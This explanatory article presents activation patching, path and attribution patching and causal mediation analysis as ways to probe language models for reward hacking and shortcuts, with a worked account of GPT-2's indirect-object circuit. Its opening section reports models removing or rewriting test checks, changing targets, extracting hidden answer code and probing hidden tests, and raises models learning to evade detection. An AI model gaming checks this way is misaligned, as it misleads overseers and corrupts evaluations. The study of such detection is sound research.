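# Activation patching and causal mediation analysis as tests for reward hacking and brittle shortcuts in language models

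## Reward hacking, shortcuts and the inside of a transformer

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Causal mediation analysis, the statistical theory of how one variable affects another through intermediate ones, gives these changes a precise interpretation. Both methods are relevant when two language models give the same correct-looking answer but one has done the task and the other has exploited the way it is scored, because the answer alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

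The problem comes from training. Once a model has learned to continue text, developers usually improve it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming the scorer is often a simple automatic check, such as whether some code passes its tests. Training pushes the model towards whatever passes the check, which is often a correct solution but can also be an easier way to pass, if one exists.

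### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training uses. The true reward is the score developers would give if they could check perfectly whether the model had done the task. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing the task. In most real settings, developers use a proxy because the true reward is hard or impossible to compute, which also makes it hard to say exactly how often hacking happens.

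*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small testbed in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to compute. It uses the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives two Python files and can rewrite both. The file solution.py holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and test.py holds the function that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if test.py returns True without an error, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. An attempt counts as hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. In this example, a model could change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or replace the check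 with a function that always returns True.

Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on the proxy reward learned to exploit these loopholes. In other runs, they first trained models to imitate about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, which is common practice, but about 1.2% of those were hacks. After this imitation stage and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of about 96%, although it had not hacked without the imitation stage. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same training.

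The two models hacked in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always removed the check in test.py. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, left the check in place and changed the target to one it could reach. Both strategies earn a proxy reward of 1, as does an honest solution.

These hacks all require editing a file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to catch them without looking inside the network. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their testbed covers only overt tampering within a single turn. Internal tests become useful when no such comparison is available, or when people disagree about what the model did.

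METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this difficulty in June 2026. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes this as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

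| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate grows more than twentyfold between the strictest and the most lenient treatment. METR doesn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which makes the interval very wide. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR has since revised the test. The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

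Reward-hacking rates vary widely among newer models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate is good news only if the detector reliably catches reward hacking. METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

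### Exploits, shortcuts and memorised answers

The Countdown-Code definition compares two scores but does not specify how the model arrived at its output. A suspiciously good result can have at least three different causes.

When a model exploits the test, its output contains steps that serve only to raise the score, such as rewriting a checker or finding an answer file. People often call this deliberate, and the word fits behaviour so plainly aimed at the scoring, but it need not imply a plan to deceive anyone. Khalifa and colleagues separate reward hacking, for which a loophole and enough training pressure suffice, from scheming, in which a model pursues objectives at odds with its designers' intent.

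A shortcut, or heuristic, is a computation that gives the right output on familiar inputs by using a cue other than the one the task intends. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, describes two standard examples from image recognition: models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide instead of their shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A language model could similarly treat the word "not" as a sign that one sentence contradicts another, which would often give the right answer.

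A memorised answer is one the model learned when the question appeared in training and reproduces without working anything out. A flawed reward may strengthen this kind of recall too.

A shortcut or a memorised answer that happens to be correct earns a proxy reward of 1 *and* a true reward of 1, so the formula for hacking does not flag it, and on that one input it arguably shouldn't. Changing the circumstances exposes these cases. The file-editing exploit stops working if the experimenter makes the test file read-only, the shortcut fails on a photograph of a fish without a fisherman, and the memorised answer is wrong when a familiar problem has new numbers.

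Khalifa and colleagues took models trained on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle, and gave them problems from HumanEval, a common programming benchmark, with up to three test cases visible and the rest hidden. A solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may be a hack, but it may also be incomplete or contain an ordinary bug. To identify hacks, they had another language model look for values copied from the visible tests, or for fixed return values that would pass those tests and little else. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human ones (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of 0.60 to 0.81). Among solutions that passed the visible tests, this method classed 4% as hacks for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 41% after the model was trained on Countdown-Code.

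Imitation followed by reinforcement learning had taught models to override the checker on Countdown-Code, but on HumanEval they hard-coded visible test values instead. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the models generalise a disposition to exploit proxy rewards, whatever the technique. That may be right, but it is a claim about a common internal cause, and the hacking rates are also consistent with other explanations. For instance, the training might have made the models worse at careful programming, so that they hard-code values when they cannot find a real solution. An experimenter who could find the supposed common cause and switch it off would have much better evidence either way.

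### Two meanings of "brittle circuit"

Researchers who look for such causes often describe what they find as a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out a given behaviour. People call circuits brittle in two senses that are easy to confuse.

The mechanism itself may be brittle, meaning it works only on a narrow range of inputs. The fish detector that relies on fingers is brittle in this sense, and so is any circuit that implements a shortcut. This brittleness is a property of the model, and users will eventually run into it.

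The researcher's explanation of a model may also be brittle. Suppose someone identifies eight components that seem to explain how a model answers a certain kind of question, but the eight no longer reproduce the behaviour when a colleague rewords the prompts or disables the remaining components in a different way. The explanation has failed, though the model may still be answering as reliably as before. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as an ordinary hazard of reverse engineering, which they describe as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. When a hypothesis fails a test, the researcher has to improve it or divide the network differently.

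Brittleness in a mechanism and brittleness in the account of it can occur separately. A safety researcher would most like to have a sturdy account of a brittle mechanism, since it shows where the model will fail. A brittle account provides little information about the model, including whether the model uses a shortcut. A strange mechanism is not necessarily brittle. The review by Sharkey and colleagues includes a small network that solved modular addition (clock arithmetic) with a Fourier transform, where a person would add and carry. This was still a valid solution, although researchers understood it only in retrospect.

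### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. The layers do not replace this vector. They read from it and add to it, and each layer does so with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions: in "The capital of France is", something has to bring information about France to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small networks of artificial neurons) work on each position separately. Across one layer, then:

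residual stream after = residual stream before + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace one component's contribution with another. An activation is the vector that a component produces at one token position during a run.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens' relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, the model gives it e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability.

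Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads generally respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Much research therefore works with directions instead. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers in an activation, and an activation can lie more or less far along it. One direction might track whether the text is in French, even if no single neuron does.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to search for many such directions at once. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

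activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. For any activation, nearly all the f's are zero. People label a feature, for example as "French" or "test files", by inspecting the texts on which it is active. The label is a hypothesis. The equation uses ≈ because the sum leaves out some of the activation, and the model may depend on the missing part.

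### Reading a signal and changing it

With SAEs, researchers extract features from the network and then work out what they mean. They can also start with a concept and look for it in the network, usually by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a prompt mentions editable tests, that information is present in them, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues include this among the field's open problems, noting that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

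An invented model with two numbers, *a* and *b*, in its residual stream shows how wide the gap can be. The model answers yes-or-no questions about code. *a* is +1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no. *b* is +1 when the prompt mentions that the test file is editable and −1 when it doesn't. The logit for "no" is always 0, and the logit for "yes" is 3*a*.

A probe that reads the sign of *b* detects editable test files with 100% accuracy, which might alarm someone auditing the model for reward hacking. But on a prompt where both numbers are +1, changing *b* to −1 leaves the logit for "yes" at 3, so the information in *b* makes no difference to the answer. Changing *a* to −1 lowers the logit from 3 to −3 and flips the answer.

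Interventions can also mislead. Suppose that in the probe's training examples, the test file was editable exactly when the right answer was yes. The probe might then learn the sum *a* + *b*, which separates those examples perfectly. Pushing the activations along that direction would move both *a* and *b* and change the model's answers. An auditor who didn't realize that both had moved might conclude that the answers depend on whether the test file is editable.

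Adding a term to the toy model shows a subtler error. Let the logit for "yes" be 3*a* + 5 × max(0, *b* − 2). On every real prompt *b* is +1 or −1, so the new term is zero and the model behaves as before. But an experimenter who sets *b* to 4 adds 10 to the logit, enough to turn any "no" into a "yes". A probe can read *b*, and changing *b* can change the answer, but the model's ordinary answers do not depend on *b*. Activation patching guards against this mistake by taking the replacement value from an actual run, where *b* is never 4. However, a mixture of two real runs can still be a state that the model would never reach on its own.

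## Activation patching step by step

An activation patching experiment runs the model on two prompts, then runs it again on the second prompt with one activation replaced by the corresponding activation from the first run. The replacement is the only difference between the two runs on the second prompt, so it causes any change in the output.

Researchers developed the technique under several names. Jesse Vig and colleagues (2020) used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as a variant of this method. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2020, 2021) made similar swaps, which they called interchange interventions. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt with random noise, and used it to look for where GPT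 models store facts.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the prompt that supplies the activation the source, and the prompt whose run receives it the destination. The steps are:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. An example is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", if the tokens match.
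2. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the destination prompt and record the output.
4. Run the destination prompt again. At one chosen component and token position, overwrite the activation with the stored one, then let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Score the output with a single number, such as how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", and compare it with the score from step 3.
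6. Repeat for other components and positions, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position, then moving to smaller ones, such as single attention heads.

The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, swapping it changes nothing, however important the component is. For example, a model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that track the language. Neither experiment finds a component that responds only to the sentence being about a location, because all three prompts are about locations.

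### A worked example: Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). The plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject.

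Their main score is the logit difference, the logit for the indirect object (the right name) minus the logit for the subject (the wrong name). It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A difference that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

A patching experiment also needs a corrupted prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt and changes the second "John" to "Mary" to make the corrupted one. The right answer is "Mary" on the clean prompt and "John" on the corrupted one. The score in every run is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", so it is positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run.

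Zhang and Nanda convert such scores into the share of the gap that a patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run, and 2 in the corrupted run with one activation patched in from the clean run. The recovery is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, 1 means it fully restored the clean value, and a negative recovery means it moved the logit difference further from its clean value.

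Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, only patches at the second occurrence of a name had much effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The sweep shows where the information about the second name travels, but not what the model does with it. Nanda points out that the model might detect the repeated name early on and send the result to the last position, or it might send the name itself and look for the repetition there. Both would produce the same patching results.

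### The heads behind the answer

Wang and colleagues looked at individual attention heads to tell such possibilities apart. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with keys from that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position. The head then copies information, called values, from the positions it attends to.

They found 26 heads that together do most of the task. In effect, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

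| Type of head | Heads | What they do in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal, using the record left at "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
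| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over when the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues also used patching to test whether the S-inhibition heads transmit the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid. They patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which only one of the two had changed. Outputs from sentences with unrelated names in the same positions lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from sentences that kept the subject's name but swapped the positions of the first two names lowered it to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. The heads transmit both kinds of information, but position has the larger effect.

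Wang and colleagues were surprised that disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Backup heads had changed their behaviour and taken over the name movers' role. The researchers suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes this, but they did not test it.

Wang and colleagues then used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. If the model relies on repetition to identify the subject, repeating the other name should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. On these passages, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The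 mechanism is therefore somewhat brittle, because it depends on a cue that usually, but not always, identifies the subject. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Noising and denoising

Nanda's sweep used denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. In causal mediation analysis, both results are indirect effects of the component, but their names vary. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, then under the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's convention the noising result is the natural indirect effect and the denoising result is the pure indirect effect. Judea Pearl's original paper instead used "natural indirect effect" for the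 denoising result.

Denoising and noising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two components, A and B, that feed into a third. In one version, the behaviour needs both A and B to carry the clean signal, while in the other, either is enough.

| How the model combines A and B | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both (A AND B) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
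| Needs only one (A OR B) | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still clean |

Denoising alone will miss both components in the first case, and noising alone will miss both in the second. The name movers and their backups behave roughly like the second case. Noising a name mover understates its normal contribution because the backups partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on this "Hydra effect" in which later components made up for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution.

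Even a clear result establishes sufficiency or necessity only under the conditions tested. When a denoised activation restores "Paris", the rest of the model is still processing an English sentence about the location of a landmark, so the result shows only that the activation was sufficient in the context of the prompt that received it. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these techniques to non-experts, limits the sufficiency claim in the same way.

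Denoising an activation also restores what every earlier component contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron is enough to restore "Prize", but denoising the head isn't, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". The head still matters, because the neuron couldn't work without it on the clean prompt. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as important.

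Necessity is also relative to the prompts tested, since noising may show that the model needs a component on one set of prompts when a different mechanism handles the same task on others. The patch may also break the behaviour simply by putting the model into a state so unusual that it stops working properly. How likely that is depends on what replaces the original activation.

### What to put in the activation's place

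Zero ablation, the crudest replacement, sets a component's output to zero and leaves the other components to compute as usual. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. For example, if a component always adds about 5, setting its output to 0 disrupts any later components that rely on that 5.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. One name always occurs twice in an IOI sentence, so averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated.

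Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. Noising is resample ablation in which the other input is a closely matched prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching between matched prompts over zero or mean ablation, because the researcher controls exactly what changes and the model tends to stay closer to its normal states.

Researchers can corrupt the prompt by replacing tokens or adding noise. Token replacement swaps the important words for similar ones, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Causal tracing instead adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the words' initial vectors, then restores clean activations to see which ones bring the answer back. Adding noise avoids the need for a matching prompt, but it produces vectors that did not occur in training.

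Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token replacement. For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts. Meng and colleagues had proposed that the model recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. With Gaussian noise, Zhang and Nanda also saw a clear peak around layer 16, but with token replacement it was hardly noticeable. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

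Some of the peak also came from restoring several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the largest joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. An effect measured for a whole window does not show that any one layer stores the fact. The original hypothesis may still be true, but the evidence for it looks much weaker under a different and equally reasonable procedure.

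Zhang and Nanda then looked for the reason in the IOI task, where the normal mechanism is better understood. On clean prompts, the name movers give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After token replacement, they do the same with the names switched. After Gaussian noise, they divide their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). This suggests that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they found that token replacement gives sharper peaks than noise for some arithmetic tasks. They still recommend token replacement wherever a suitable matching prompt exists.

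The results also depend on which words are replaced. Zhang and Nanda found that patching missed most of the name movers when they corrupted only the second "John", but nearly every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". The task is the same in all of these prompts, but patching traces different information through the model depending on which words change.

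### Choosing the score

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores for every patch, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run. Where the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most. It is a roughly linear function of the final residual stream, so a component that raises it by 1 gets about the same credit regardless of the other components' outputs. By contrast, adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

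Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small's negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right name, so denoising them should lower its probability. But in Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, that probability averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet their detection threshold. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the starting probability was about 0.0005, and they missed both heads. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads in each experiment.

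All-or-nothing scores such as accuracy are worse for exploration. If ten heads each contribute a little, removing any one may not change the answer, so all ten could look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy more suitable at the end of an investigation, to check whether a proposed circuit can do the task.

The logit difference also has a weakness. It rises when either the right answer becomes more likely or the wrong one becomes less likely, so a patch that only damages the model may appear to help. In Nanda's example, the logit difference is −*x* in the corrupted run and +*x* in the clean run. A patch that gives the two names equal logits brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. In the invented example above, with scores of −1 and 3, the same damage would count as 25%. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals the problem.

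### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything that depends on it in later layers, so the head may have affected the output directly or through other heads. Path patching separates these routes by changing only the signal that one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver), while other recipients still get the original signal.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for attention heads. They first run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with unrelated names, and store both sets of activations. In a third run, on the original prompt, they replace the sender head's output with its output from the second prompt, hold every other head at its original output, and record the receiver's resulting input. In a fourth run, also on the original prompt, they replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one and let the rest of the model run normally.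 MLPs between the sender and the receiver are recomputed in the third run, so a "direct" path may still pass through an MLP.

*Interpretability in the Wild* traced GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification backwards from the logits. Patching the direct paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference, which identified these heads as name movers. Patching the same paths from heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Patching paths into the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads, and repeating the process identified the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

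Suppose head A affects the output and head B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act directly while B adjusts the strength of its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these arrangements look the same under ordinary patching. Path patching distinguishes them, because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Researchers list the paths they think matter and feed an unrelated input through all the others. If the list is complete, the output should barely change. The paper tested this on induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, such as completing "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" appeared earlier. In a small two-layer model, the standard account of how these heads work explained only 28% of their effect.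 Including extra paths through the first layer raised this to 49%.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component at every position. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients. Nanda estimates that it would be about 30,000 times faster in this example.

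The gradient says how quickly the score would change if an activation changed slightly. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays constant all the way from the corrupted value to the clean one:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the score at the corrupted activation

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The estimate is exact if the score is a linear function of the activation. If the score is instead the square of a single-number activation that is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, the true effect of the patch is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4, half the true value.

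In Nanda's tests on the IOI task, the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers. They were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch makes a large change. The effects of connections between components can be harder to estimate than those of the components themselves. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the actual size.

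The gradient can underestimate the effect of patching an attention head's query. When a head already gives nearly all of its attention to one position, a small change to its query has little effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the whole query might still redirect the head. AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) found that many important queries and keys were ranked low for this reason. It corrects this by calculating the new attention exactly and using the gradient only for what follows.

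*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of attribution patching's error comes from how the later network responds, not from the component itself. Zhang and Wang tested fourteen model-task combinations, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, head 4.11 ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous-token head.

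They propose adding a term for how the gradient itself changes along the way:

corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the difference between the two activations, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In the example of the square, the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 8. In real networks, the correction moved head 4.11 up to 12th place and reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen combinations, but for factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B the error only fell from 53.2% to 50.5%. For the IOI task in Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps reduced that error to 18%.

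Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidate components, then checking them with exact patches. Missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the check catches only the second mistake. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use a few exact patches to learn the errors in attribution patching and correct its estimates for components they haven't patched. They found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2.

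## What a patch measures: direct, indirect and interaction effects

Noising and denoising the same component often give different numbers, and causal mediation analysis explains what each one measures. Judea Pearl illustrated the theory in 2001 with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug influences their health both directly and through the aspirin. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that carries part of the cause's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this reasoning to language models. The prompt corresponds to the drug, the model's output to the patient's health, and an attention head or neuron to the aspirin.

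A researcher can run a language model on both prompts and compare the results. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the analysis relies on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. The researcher can also create combinations that a patient never experiences, such as by inserting an attention head's state from one prompt into a run on the other.

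### Four runs

The clean prompt is *a* and the corrupted prompt is *a′*. M(*a*) and M(*a′*) are the activations of one component, M, on the two prompts, and Y is the output score. Each prompt can be combined with either activation, which gives four combinations.

| Run | Prompt | Activation of M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | *a* | M(*a*) | Y(*a*) |
| Corrupted | *a′* | M(*a′*) | Y(*a′*) |
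| Noised | *a* | M(*a′*) | Y(*a*, M(*a′*)) |
| Denoised | *a′* | M(*a*) | Y(*a′*, M(*a*)) |

The mediation quantities are differences between these scores:

- Total effect: TE = Y(*a*) − Y(*a′*)
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*, M(*a′*))
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(*a′*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a′*)
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(*a*, M(*a′*)) − Y(*a′*)
- Interaction effect: INT = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*, M(*a′*)) − Y(*a′*, M(*a*)) + Y(*a′*)

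The natural indirect effect (NIE) is how much the score falls when only M's activation in the clean run is replaced with its corrupted value. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is how much the score rises when only M's clean activation is patched into the corrupted run. The pure direct effect (PDE) is how much the score changes when the prompt is switched from corrupted to clean while M keeps its corrupted activation.

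The first two terms of INT are the NIE, and the last two are the PIE with its sign reversed. So INT = NIE − PIE, or

NIE = PIE + INT

Adding the NIE and the PDE cancels the noised score and leaves the total effect, which gives

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

In the earlier example of recovery, the clean score is 3, the corrupted score is −1, and the denoised score is 2. If the noised score is 1, then TE = 4, PIE = 3, NIE = 2, PDE = 2 and INT = −1. The component contributes 3 points when the rest of the model is processing the corrupted prompt, but only 2 when it is processing the clean one. The recovery of 0.75 is the PIE divided by the TE.

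These names follow VanderWeele, so Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the PIE here. Swapping which prompt counts as clean exchanges the NIE and the PIE and reverses their signs, but leaves INT unchanged. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking which prompt each patched run started from. In a study of reward hacking, the clean run is the one in which the model cheats, so the NIE measures how much of the preference for cheating disappears when one component gets its activation from an honest run.

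### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 models sentences such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In their worked example, this ratio was 0.14, and replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to 13.1. The total effect, measured as a proportional change, was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. Their full set had 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the model learned the association in training.

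Vig and colleagues then kept the "nurse" sentence and patched in neuron activations from the "man" sentence at the position of the profession word. If the "man" sentence is *a*, this is denoising. They use Pearl's name for the result, but it is the PIE, measured as a proportional change.

Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. But in GPT-2 small, the neurons' individual effects added up to only 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other's effects. Part of the gap may arise because effects are measured as proportional changes in a ratio, and independent contributions to a ratio multiply. For example, three patches that each double the ratio have individual effects of 1, which add up to 3, but together they multiply the ratio by eight, an effect of 7.

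Attention heads behaved differently. To test them, Vig and colleagues compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring" after prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They changed "she" to "he" and patched the heads' attention weights, which determine how much each head attends to each earlier word. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' individual effects was within about 11% of the effect of patching all heads together.

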